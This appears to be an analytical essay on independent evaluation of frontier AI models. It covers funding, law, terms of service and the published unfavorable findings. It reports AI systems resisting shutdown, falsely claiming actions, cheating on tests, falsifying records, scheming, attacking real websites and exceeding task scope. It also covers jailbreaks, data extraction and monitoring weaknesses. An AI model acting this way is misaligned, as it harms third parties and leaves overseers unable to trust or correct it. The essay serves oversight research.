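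| Outcome | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favorable results on efficacy | 1.27 | 1.19 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favorable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Favorable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Conclusions that agreed with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

The first ratio implies that if 50 of 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 of 100 sponsored studies would. The last row is the most relevant to softened reports. Sponsored studies were less likely to reach conclusions that matched their own data, which suggests that sponsors can influence the interpretation as well as the experiment.

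The review also found that industry-sponsored studies looked no worse on most standard signs of bias, such as how they assigned patients to treatments. They did better on blinding, which keeps patients or researchers from knowing who received which treatment. An AI evaluation could likewise meet every item on a methods checklist and still favor the developer.

There are three reasons not to apply these ratios directly to AI. Companies may sponsor studies of products that already look promising, which would produce more favorable results even if nobody distorted the findings. AI safety evaluations are also more like studies of harms than of efficacy, and the evidence on harms came from only four papers, with an interval wide enough to include a large effect in either direction. Finally, a drug company often designs the study or supplies much of its budget, whereas METR takes no payment and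 chooses its own tests. Accenture's paid work for Anthropic is closer to the medical cases.

Access may create stronger dependence than money does. A critic of a drug company can often use another funder's money to study the drug once it is on sale, but an internal-only model never goes on sale.

### Why a developer might keep its critics

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) says that outside assessments can help build confidence in safety claims. A commentary in Fortune (2026) compares them to financial audits, which became an expected sign of corporate credibility, and adds that insurers need a trusted outside assessment before they can price catastrophic AI risks. An evaluator that never criticized anyone could neither build that confidence nor help insurers price the risks.

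An evaluator's reputation gives it a reason not to soften its reports, because people would stop trusting it if they found out. A good reputation also gives it some protection against being dropped after a bad report, because people would suspect that the developer had something to hide.

A simple calculation shows when this protection is enough. Softening a report pays for a purely self-interested evaluator when

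*d* × *A* > *e* × *R*

where *d* is how much candor reduces the chance of another invitation, *A* is the value of that invitation, *e* is the chance that someone exposes the softening, and *R* is the value of the reputation the evaluator would lose. Suppose candor cuts the chance of another invitation from 90% to 70%, the invitation is worth 100, and the reputation is worth 300. If the chance of exposure is 5%, softening gains 20 and costs 15, so it pays. If the chance of exposure is 10%, it costs 30 and no longer pays.

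The numbers are invented, and most evaluators presumably care about the truth as well as their own interests. But the calculation suggests why reputation protects some reports better than others. An evaluator that hides a failed test is fairly likely to be exposed if others can repeat the test on a public model. It is much less likely to be exposed if it writes "some concerns" instead of "serious concerns" about records that only it and the developer have read. Reputation is therefore weakest as a safeguard in embedded evaluations, where the evaluator also has the most valuable access to lose.

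Well-known evaluators are better protected against being dropped, because more people would notice. Many would notice if OpenAI stopped working with METR, but few would if it stopped working with a three-person group that specializes in one kind of biological risk. A developer that uses several evaluators can also replace one of them with less attention than a developer that relies on a single famous one.

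### Paying evaluators from somewhere else

Koivula and Tlaie propose that the leading AI companies pay into a common fund, which would select and pay the assessors. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. For companies that were spending $19 billion to $100 billion, this would have come to roughly $10 million to $50 million each, about what a large American company pays for its financial audit. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, and assessors would rotate so that none spent too long with one company.

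A fund like this would remove much of the incentive to please a particular paying client. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, described to CNBC what an auditor worries about after an unfavorable report: "Is my business going to dry up?" Assessors would still share a weaker incentive to please the industry as a whole, which would be paying them and might prefer assessors who did not alarm the public. Koivula and Tlaie want to start the fund through the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own body, so its independence would depend heavily on who appointed the people running it.

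Anthropic has also said that funding should come from pooled or government sources in the long term. Philanthropic donors already pay for some of the work, and nonprofits were discussing pilots at Anthropic that they would fund themselves. But donors can change their priorities. Some may also have investments in AI companies, so evaluators should disclose large gifts as well as payments from developers.

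None of these arrangements gives the evaluator a right of access to the company. If a fund assigned METR to a developer that disliked METR's last report, the developer could still refuse. Koivula and Tlaie partly address this by calling for a protected channel for assessors to report interference, and for sanctions on companies that retaliate. These measures would work well against a company that ended an evaluation halfway through, but not against one that claimed its schedule was full.

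### Laws that take away the choice

A law could require developers to give evaluators access, which would reduce the risk of speaking candidly much more directly. In late September 2026 NPR reported that no law yet required third-party evaluations or set how extensive they should be. That month Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed two bills on independent verification organizations, which check AI companies' safety practices. One established what he called a "first-in-the-nation framework", and the other created a state registry of AI auditors. Connecticut and Virginia have also taken steps, according to CNBC.

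The policy nonprofit Fathom wants the government to license evaluators to test whether companies meet safety criteria. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, warned CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators could depend on the labs for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff". Fathom helped draft the verification provisions of the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026.

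A license can show that an evaluator is competent, but it does not make the evaluator independent if the developer can choose and pay any licensed firm it likes. The law required Enron to have its accounts audited, and the audits still failed. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend standard terms that stop companies from shopping for favorable auditors. They also want an "auditor of auditors" that can revoke accreditation, modeled on the board that oversees American accounting firms.

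OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the California bills. They may sincerely want a common standard, which would stop a less careful competitor from gaining an advantage. They may also expect the rules to be easy to comply with. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global affairs chief, said the company would prefer federal requirements.

The European Union may settle the question of commercial ties sooner. In June, the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) asked experts how independent outside evaluators should be, and what qualifications they should have, under its code of practice for the most powerful general-purpose models. Signing the code is voluntary, but a strict definition of independence could make it hard for a signatory to present a business partner as an outside evaluator.

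A legally required audit might not produce a public report. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and to say how far third-party evaluators were involved. They may redact trade secrets, but must generally describe what kind of information they removed and why. This gives readers something like Apollo's "meta-transparency" for the developer's own documents. It doesn't give evaluators a right to publish, and a developer that used none can comply by saying so.

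Government reviews could be even less public. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) objected to a confidential process and urged President Trump to release the voluntary framework under which federal officials review frontier models. Government reviewers may have less to fear from a developer than METR does, but the public gains little from this if their findings stay inside the government.

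To remove the dependence, a law would have to guarantee access, let someone other than the developer choose and pay the evaluator, and give the evaluator a right to publish its conclusions. Most proposals focus on who may conduct an audit. That helps with quality, but a licensed evaluator that needs the developer's goodwill to get its next job has much the same reason to soften its criticism as an unlicensed one.

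## Research on public models without any agreement

Once a model is publicly available, researchers can study it without an invitation, so the developer cannot punish an unfavorable report by refusing to invite them again. They can open an account and query the model through the developer's website or its API, which lets a program send prompts and collect answers. If the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it learned, anyone can download the model and run it on their own computers. Neither route requires a nondisclosure agreement, but accounts come with terms of service and downloaded models come with a license.

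### What the terms of service forbid

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which took effect on 1 January, cover individual users of ChatGPT outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and Britain. They don't require users to submit papers for approval, though users must follow a separate sharing and publication policy. Users own what the model writes for them, whereas OpenAI appears to own the tester's results under some of its testing contracts.

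The restrictions mostly concern how a researcher obtains a transcript. Users may not "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations", reverse engineer the models, extract data automatically, or use output to develop competing models. The ban on bypassing safeguards matters most for safety research, because testing whether a safeguard works requires trying to defeat it, often with a jailbreak (a prompt designed to make the model ignore its rules).

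Business and API customers sign different terms. A 2025 copy of OpenAI's *Services Agreement* repeats the bans on reverse engineering and bypassing safeguards but allows customers to extract data in the ways the service permits. A researcher can therefore run 5,000 prompts through the API, but not by automating the ChatGPT website. This makes it harder to study what the public experiences, because the website adds its own instructions and features to the model.

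Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers both kinds of customer. It forbids jailbreaking, and training a model on Claude's outputs, "without prior authorization from Anthropic". Anthropic also runs verification programs for cybersecurity and the life sciences, through which users can apply for adjusted safeguards. Researchers may therefore get permission, but asking for it means telling the company what they are studying before they have a result. The policy also forbids "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". A monitoring system might mistake a long stress test for such behavior, though a test done for research should not count as "needless".

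Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), which took effect on 8 October that year, contains a broader clause. It bars users from conduct that Anthropic reasonably believes exposes it to "detriment of any type, including reputational harms". The clause restricts how people use the service, so publishing an article is probably not a breach in itself, but gathering the evidence for it might be. There is no public sign that Anthropic has used the clause against a researcher, and it doesn't apply to API keys, which come under the company's commercial terms. Still, a company that wants outside scrutiny would lose little by deleting "including reputational harms".

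*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Muir and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as of November 2025 and found substantial variation. The table shows how OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules affect some ordinary research methods.

| Method | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Asking questions and publishing the answers | Allowed | Allowed |
| Running thousands of prompts by script | Through the API | Through the API |
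| Jailbreaking the model to test its safeguards | Forbidden | Forbidden without authorization |
| Training another model on the answers | Forbidden if the model competes with OpenAI's | Forbidden without authorization |
| Working out the model's hidden design from its answers | Forbidden as reverse engineering | Forbidden as reverse engineering |

The usual penalty for breaking a lab's terms is losing the account. OpenAI can suspend users who breach its terms, or whose use "could cause risk or harm to OpenAI, our users, or anyone else", and suspended users can appeal to its support team. Anthropic can slow, limit or end a user's access if it suspects a violation, and a banned user who opens another account commits another violation. A researcher who loses access halfway through a study may have to publish an incomplete comparison or drop the model from the paper.

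Developers have a good reason for these rules. A researcher testing whether a model will refuse to help with a nerve agent sends much the same prompts as a person who wants to make one. If a company exempted everyone who claimed to be a researcher, attackers could easily make the same claim. That justifies monitoring accounts and blocking dangerous answers, but it is a weaker argument for refusing to restore an account once its owner has shown what the work was for.

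### Computer-misuse and copyright law

In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorization, and companies can also sue under it. In 2022 the Justice Department announced that it would no longer bring criminal charges over good-faith security research, according to CyberScoop. That policy does not stop companies from suing.

It also covers only security research. Tricking a model into revealing another customer's password clearly qualifies, but showing that it rates job applicants by their surnames, or falsely reports that it has finished a task, may not. At the October 2024 workshop that Stanford HAI helped organize, Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council, which works on security-testing law, said that the law should explicitly cover research on bias, toxicity and other harmful outputs. He added that real examples of research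 the law had discouraged would help make the case, which suggests that advocates had few to offer.

Copyright law is a smaller obstacle. American law forbids breaking the technical locks on copyrighted works, including software, but makes an exemption for security research. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended against a similar exemption for research on bias and harmful output in AI. It thought the researchers' difficulties came mainly from companies' control of their own platforms, which an exemption would not change.

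### The safe harbor proposal

Companies could remove most of these risks by promising not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, March 2024) proposed both promises, calling the first a legal safe harbor and the second a technical one. A researcher with only the legal promise could still lose access to the model.

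To deal with attackers who pose as researchers, they suggested that companies let universities or other trusted bodies vet applicants, or give suspended researchers an independent appeal. Either would be slower than an automatic exemption, but would take the decision away from the company whose model is being criticized.

One of the 23 authors, the film artist Reid Southen, had shown that the image generator Midjourney would produce near copies of frames from well-known films. By his account, Midjourney banned him, and then banned the new accounts he opened. He lost money and time because of the bans, but still published the images with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus.

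It is harder to know how many researchers gave up. In an October talk, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre (2024) described lost accounts, fears about job prospects and a chilling effect on research. Fear of suspension can stop a study even if the company would never have suspended anyone, but researchers may also blame the terms of service for projects they would have abandoned anyway.

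Longpre and colleagues examined seven leading developers and found that none offered comprehensive protection. They report that OpenAI widened its safe harbor after seeing an early draft, so at least one company was willing to make the change before anyone had published a complaint. Eleven months later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) still found that no major developer protected outside evaluation comprehensively, and that company policies often discouraged it.

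Researchers also lack an agreed way to report what they find. Nicholas Carlini told the 2024 workshop that ordinary software testing has rules about whom to tell and when, but that his procedure for AI flaws was to write a paper and upload it. Telling the developer may not be enough if hundreds of other companies have built the flawed model into their products. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face presented a framework for coordinated flaw disclosure, with a process for settling disputes over whether a behavior is a flaw. Such disputes can arise because a developer may sincerely see a model's flattery as politeness, whereas people usually agree that a stolen password is a security problem.

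In March 2025 Longpre and a larger group developed the idea in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They proposed a standard form for reporting flaws, disclosure programs at each developer with legal protection for those who report, and a shared body to pass reports to every company affected. Such a system would help publication if researchers could go public a set time after reporting a flaw. But if companies paid for reports on condition of silence, as bug bounties sometimes do, researchers who accepted would be restricted in much the same way as testers under an NDA.

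In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), a company that runs bounty programs, published a ready-made safe harbor for AI research that any company can adopt. A company that adopts it authorizes research whose results serve primarily to promote the safety or security of the AI system or its users. Researchers may not qualify if they withhold findings until someone pays or reverse engineer a system to create a competing product. This restriction on reverse engineering is narrower than the one in the developers' own terms, which forbid it for any purpose. The safe harbor covers only the adopting company's systems, so a researcher who tests a chatbot built on another firm's model might need promises from both companies.

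It is not clear that any frontier developer had adopted this wording for its main models by late 2026. OpenAI's 2024 change and Anthropic's verification programs gave researchers partial protection, but OpenAI's *Terms of Use* still contained no general exception for safety research. Researchers therefore have to look for permission in other documents, which the company can change.

### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

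A safe harbor covers the use of a model, so it would not have helped two small nonprofits that OpenAI subpoenaed in 2025. A subpoena is a legal demand for documents or testimony, which a party to a lawsuit can serve on people outside the case. OpenAI was then defending itself in a lawsuit Elon Musk had brought over its move toward a for-profit structure.

Encode, an AI policy group with three full-time staff, had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments and campaigned for SB 53, the California law that protects some AI whistleblowers. In early August, OpenAI served one subpoena on Encode and another on its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, according to *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025). A sheriff's deputy delivered Calvin's subpoena to his home at dinner time. Calvin made the full story public in October, after the governor had signed SB 53, and said he had waited to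 avoid distracting from the bill.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called the subpoenas a routine step in litigation. He said it was odd for a safety group to side with Musk, that Encode had not fully disclosed its funding, and that OpenAI wanted to know whether a competitor was behind Encode. He also said that process servers are often off-duty deputies, that this one had phoned ahead, and that OpenAI had commented on SB 53 but not opposed it. Calvin had already said that Musk did not fund Encode and that the group had never spoken to him.

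*OpenAI #15*, on Mowshowitz's blog thezvi, reproduces the nine requests, which Kwon released. Several fit his explanation, such as those for records of Musk's donations or Musk's involvement in founding Encode. But request 7 was for "All Documents and Communications concerning SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI", and two others were for everything about OpenAI's governance and all of Encode's funding sources. Kwon answered that "all documents" is standard language, which lawyers on each side then negotiate down. Such requests usually do work that way, but a group with three employees has to pay for the negotiation. Calvin says that his side objected to handing over private communications and that OpenAI never replied.

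The other group, the Midas Project, had organized an open letter about OpenAI's restructuring but had not taken part in Musk's case, according to its founder, Tyler Johnston. Kwon said that the group had run campaigns backing Musk's opposition to the restructuring, and that this raised the same questions about money and coordination. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* also reports these questions in the wider dispute. Johnston said that OpenAI had in effect demanded a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had spoken to about the restructuring.

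An outside researcher who learns something from a worried employee may be unable to protect that person if a court enforces such a demand. After the dismissals of October 2026, an OpenAI employee would have reason to think about this before calling a nonprofit.

Neither group had published a test of a model. Both were fighting OpenAI over its corporate structure, and Encode was also fighting it over legislation, so the subpoenas are poor evidence of how OpenAI treats people who report dangerous model behavior. The subpoenas also didn't silence anyone for long, since both men described them in public at length. But Johnston thought the demand might have worked on someone less experienced or more easily intimidated, and a researcher at an organization that both tests models and lobbies could reasonably worry about receiving a subpoena.

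### Findings from ordinary access

Palisade Research, a safety nonprofit, produced one of the best-known unfavorable findings of this kind in May 2025. It gave models a series of computer tasks. Partway through, a model learned that asking for the next task would run a script that shut it down. Palisade had told it, "If that happens, please allow yourself to be shut down." Palisade counted a model as resisting shutdown if it disabled the script and carried on.

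TechRepublic's *These AI Models From OpenAI Defy Shutdown Commands, Sabotage Scripts* reports that in 100 runs of each model, OpenAI's codex-mini sabotaged the shutdown script 12 times, o3 did so 7 times and o4-mini once. Claude, Gemini and Grok never did. When Palisade removed the sentence asking models to allow the shutdown, o3 sabotaged the script 79 times.

The sample is large enough to distinguish codex-mini from competing models, but not o4-mini. A model that never resists in 100 runs could still have a true rate of up to about 3%, so the difference between one case and none means little. The jump from 7 to 79 is far too large to be chance. OpenAI could say it shows that the model mostly obeys clear instructions, while a critic could say that people will often forget to give them.

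OpenAI does not appear to have publicly disputed the counts. A more detailed objection came from other outsiders in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), which examines Palisade's later, larger study of 13 models. The paper accepts that some leading systems may already resist shutdown in some situations, but questions whether this evidence can support the much stronger claim that future systems will resist when the result would be an existential catastrophe. It also argues that most of the results for 12 of the 13 models could well count as evidence against widespread resistance.

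This is how criticism of a finding should work. Palisade's critics could argue about the design, and anyone who doubted the counts could rerun the test on the same models without guessing what a developer had redacted.

Carlini's work on extracting training data drew a clearer response from a developer. In November 2023, he and his colleagues reported that asking ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever could make it output memorized training text, including real people's contact details. They recovered more than 10,000 passages with about $200 of queries. They told OpenAI at the end of August and waited 90 days before publishing. After publication, ChatGPT began warning users that asking it to repeat a word endlessly might break its rules. This blocked that trick, but the memorized text could still be in the model.

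Carlini did not work for OpenAI, but he worked at Google DeepMind at the time, so he needed his employer's approval to publish, which a university researcher would not have needed. OpenAI's current terms forbid extracting data except as the service permits, so researchers who ran such a study now might also lose their accounts.

Some famous outside findings came from special access. In April 2025 Transluce reported that o3 often claimed to have taken actions it had not taken, such as running code on a laptop of its own. Any customer can easily look for this behavior, but Transluce had tested a pre-release version, which OpenAI had to provide.

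### What a customer cannot see

Palisade could count how often o3 sabotaged the shutdown script, but could not establish why. It suspected that training had rewarded models more for getting around obstacles than for following instructions. To check, it would have needed the training records and earlier versions of the model, which could show when the behavior appeared. Reading o3's raw reasoning would also have helped, but OpenAI gives customers only a summary. Embedded evaluators can sometimes get such material, but a customer can only propose an explanation and wait for the developer to confirm or deny it.

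Customers also learn nothing about models the company keeps internal, or about internal incidents it does not disclose. If o3 had disabled a safeguard during OpenAI's own work in early 2025, Palisade's result would have meant something quite different, but Palisade could not check OpenAI's logs for such an incident.

Downloadable models remove some of these limits. The researcher can read everything the model writes, including its reasoning, and can examine its internal activity or retrain it. No company can cut off access, and the model does not change between experiments. METR's reports on DeepSeek and Qwen needed no developer's approval. But developers who release weights rarely release the training data, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not release the weights of their strongest models.

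A developer can also object that a finding is out of date. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, less than three months after Palisade's first results, so it was fair to ask whether the o3 figures still applied to the newest model. Palisade responded by testing newer models as well. That works only as long as researchers keep funding new tests, and once a company withdraws an old model, the original result can't be repeated. The objection is sometimes right. For example, a difference in versions may explain part of the gap between Epoch AI's mathematics score for o3 and OpenAI's.

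The charge that a test is unrealistic is harder to answer from outside. Few people ask a model to work through a list of exercises while a script is set to switch it off, so Palisade's percentages are weak evidence of how often a model would resist an operator in an office. OpenAI is much better placed to find out, because it has records of its own staff using its agents for real work. It published figures from simulated internal work when they favored Astra. If OpenAI dismissed an outside test as artificial, the most convincing reply would be the same kind of figures for the behavior in question, but a researcher with only a customer's account cannot make OpenAI produce them.

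## What the published record of unfavorable findings shows

Outsiders with privileged access do publish unfavorable findings, meaning those that make a model, a safeguard or a developer's safety argument look worse than the developer would like. The table lists ten, from May 2025 to October 2026. It excludes studies of public models because they need nobody's consent.

| Finding | Published | Access terms | Who published it | Developer's response |
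|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research advised against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Early version, before release | Anthropic | Said it had largely fixed the problem in later versions |
| The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent | September 2025 | Voluntary agreement, with early access | OpenAI | Worked with CAISI to resolve them |
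| METR judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported a claim of very low risk | Spring 2026 | Non-public material from Anthropic | METR | Gave METR staff much broader access in October |
| METR documented 44 incidents of agents acting against their users' intentions | May 2026 | Internal models and records from four developers | METR | Chose which non-public facts METR could disclose, but not its conclusions |
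| METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more than any public model it had run in the same setup | June 2026 | Nondisclosure agreement; OpenAI could block some conclusions | METR | Approved the post |
| The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI had acted against real people and organizations during a test | August 2026 | Special access with some safety filters off | AISI | OpenAI published its own account the same day |
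| Irregular found that OpenAI models had broken into a real website during a test | August 2026 | Outside testing partner | OpenAI | Promised to review how it handles outside testing |
| METR and Redwood Research described how OpenAI's agents cooperated in the Hugging Face attack | August 2026 | Six days on site; OpenAI could redact non-public information | METR and Redwood | Supported publication and issued its own report |
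| AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out more forbidden attacks in simulations than its predecessors | September 2026 | Access before release with cyber filters off | AISI | Had reported at launch that Astra was less likely overall to break restrictions |
| METR and Redwood found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its models | October 2026 | Escorted work on OpenAI's devices; no right to disclose redactions | METR and Redwood, in summary only | Said it had repaired the weaknesses affecting working safeguards |

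Eight of the ten findings involve OpenAI's models or safeguards, and four involve Anthropic's. Google and Meta appear only in METR's May report, which covered four companies together. Outsiders may have found little wrong with Google's and Meta's models, or may have had less access to them or less freedom to publish.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In late July 2026 OpenAI let three outsiders into its San Francisco offices to study how its agents had come to attack Hugging Face. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra worked for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research joined them on contract. They used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI.

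In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Flaws in a cybersecurity test had left many of the agents with impossible tasks, and they were trying to learn how to fool the program that scored the test. They also researched ways to falsify their own records, and the investigators found small falsified passages in roughly 7% of the transcripts they examined.

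OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, from the evening of 29 July to the evening of 31 July. The investigators could read the logs only in its offices and stayed until ten each night, according to a New York Times article that ran in The Indian Express as *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. OpenAI invited them back for 5 and 6 August and again for 15 and 16 August.

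The extra visits changed the findings. At first the team had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. The investigators pointed out the gaps in that selection, and for the last visit OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. Until then, the team had thought that PHASEONE, a name that appeared throughout the messages, referred to a stage of a project, but it was an agent that had organized much of the work. Cotra told the New York Times that the team learned only on its last day about the complex way the agents organized themselves. If OpenAI had ended the team's access after the planned two days, the public might have received a sincere report with important mistakes that had nothing to do with redaction.

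The team could also check whether OpenAI had handed over everything relevant, which outsiders can rarely do. It picked 100 random messages from the message board, looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one, and concluded that the agents in its transcripts had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. Both sets of records came from OpenAI, but the company would have had difficulty withholding an important group of transcripts without leaving a visible gap.

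#### What the investigators could not study or publish

OpenAI set the scope, which formally ran from 26 June to 13 July. That was a little longer than press accounts suggested, but nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The investigators agreed not to assess how the behavior had arisen in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the agents had penetrated its systems, or whether its planned repairs were adequate. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR had just argued that outsiders should trace misbehavior to its causes and be able to run the models involved and analyze their training data. At OpenAI, the team could neither run the main model, which the company said it had deactivated and encrypted, nor analyze its training data.

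Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, told the New York Times that the investigation covered "arguably not even the most important parts". He thought the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure probably mattered more for judging how serious the incident was and whether OpenAI was fixing it.

Within the agreed scope, OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a general description of the terms. To protect its intellectual property, it limited the team to thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, whereas the private report to OpenAI had more than 100. The investigators paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases. They also negotiated with OpenAI over how to describe each redaction, and stated on the cover that nothing important to their conclusions was missing except where the text noted it. If OpenAI had removed something important and refused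 every description of it, the investigators could have changed that statement to warn readers.

Most transcripts were extremely long, so the team used AI agents to read them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. Wijk told the New York Times that the analysis was "very credulous" about the rogue agents' reasoning. In one case, an analysis agent described a plainly deceptive act without making the deception clear. A second agent, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have exaggerated, partly because the other rogue agents had approved the act. The team did not notice the model lying but could not rule it out. Greenblatt later wrote that the AI's reports were often "wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", as quoted by Mother Jones. More days on site would have allowed more checking by hand, so a developer that sets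 a short schedule also affects how reliable the report is.

An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company had supported publication and that the collaboration set an important precedent. The investigators said much the same. A commenter on the LessWrong posting of the report was angrier, objecting that OpenAI had demanded very restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access and editorial independence that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates a crash.

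The terms evidently did not stop the investigators from giving alarming opinions in their own names. Cotra called the attack a major warning shot, and possibly the last one, in a personal post, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026). She wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). The report's main conclusions include nothing that strong. Once the evidence was public, OpenAI had little control over how Cotra interpreted it.

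This is strong evidence that a developer will let outsiders describe an embarrassing incident in detail, but weaker evidence about incidents that haven't been made public. OpenAI had already admitted the attack in July, and keeping outsiders away after that might have looked worse than anything they found.

### The UK AI Security Institute's reports

AISI published a run of unfavorable findings in the summer and autumn of 2026. On 21 July it reported that every model it had tested sometimes tried to cheat on its cybersecurity evaluations. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of cases, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026).

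A week later AISI discovered a much more serious problem in one of its own tests. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a research system, and they contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. AISI published its *Incident Report* (2026) on 4 August. It had run a simulated hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, the agents took 19 actions on the live internet against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive its maintainers. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of actual harm.

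Sol's two actions came from a single run, so Mythos 5 must have acted out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%, and Sol in one of 35, or 3%. Those figures don't measure the models' normal rates of misconduct. The runs were not independent, because one Mythos 5 agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and reused. AISI had also switched off the companies' filters against cyberattacks and given the agents open internet access.

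AISI attributed part of this to its own mistakes. In some runs, it had misconfigured the task so that the agent wrongly believed there was no permitted solution. It had also not told the agents to avoid deceiving people online, and nobody was monitoring the runs live. Its disclosure of these mistakes suggests that it wasn't only trying to embarrass the two companies. AISI also planned to have METR review the incident, and on 23 October it published a follow-up about why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did.

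AISI told OpenAI about the incident on 3 August and both published the next day, so OpenAI had little time to object. OpenAI (2026) accepted AISI's findings about Sol, described both actions, and stressed that the test conditions did not match ordinary use. It also said it would review how it assesses testers' requests for internet access or weaker safeguards. The review is sensible after an agent has attacked strangers, but stricter conditions could also make such behavior harder to find. If AISI had tested Sol with OpenAI's cyber filters on, it might never have seen those two actions.

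AISI's report of 28 September on GPT-6 Astra is better evidence of independence, because it concerned OpenAI's newest flagship model and did not depend on an accident. AISI tested Astra before its release, in a simulation with no access to live systems. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed an attack on software outside the test's scope in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 never did. Even after AISI rewrote the instructions to make the limits explicit, Astra occasionally attacked simulated targets outside them.

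Astra often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgment, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A defender could argue that a person would have refused. AISI also warned that Astra might have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation, and noted that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block such attacks.

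At launch, OpenAI had said that its own tests showed Astra was less likely overall than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Both results can be right, because OpenAI summarized many tests, while AISI built scenarios from earlier incidents to bring out one kind of failure. But a company's overall figure can hide the situation in which its new model does worse, and AISI could describe that situation publicly in its own words.

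The full account came out 25 days after OpenAI began releasing Astra. Some customers may have seen a shorter one earlier. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary by the analyst firm Futurum Group, mentions AISI's result and a mixed result from Apollo Research in what seems to be a discussion of OpenAI's own launch documents.

AISI kept its access. It later tested GPT-6.2 Astra without the public version's protections against cyberattacks, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The model broke into a simulated company network in all 12 attempts, though AISI had spent five months building the network and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed. It is debatable whether this result is unfavorable, since it is frightening news for businesses but also shows how capable OpenAI's product is. A developer has mixed motives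 for suppressing such a result, so publication of dangerous-capability findings is weak evidence that findings of deception or poor monitoring would also be published.

### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

Apollo Research's 2025 advice to Anthropic was blunter than anything in the two 2026 cases. Apollo tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 for scheming, in which a model pursues a goal by deceiving the people overseeing it. Apollo found such frequent scheming and deception, in situations where deception would help the model, that it advised against deploying that version inside or outside the company. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, published with the model in May 2025, the early version had tried to fabricate legal documents and leave hidden notes for future copies of itself. Apollo thought these attempts would probably not have worked in practice.

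Anthropic did not dispute the finding. It replied in the same document that the early version had been far too willing to follow harmful instructions. It said it had seen similar problems itself and had largely fixed them in later versions.

Few companies publish an outsider's advice not to release a model, as Anthropic did with Apollo's. But the advice concerned an earlier version than the one Anthropic was selling, so it reflected almost favorably on the testing process. Publishing it would have been a much harder decision if Apollo had said the same of the final model a week before launch. Anthropic also published the advice only on the day the model came out, so nobody outside could use it to argue for a delay.

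### Who publishes, and whether the model has a name

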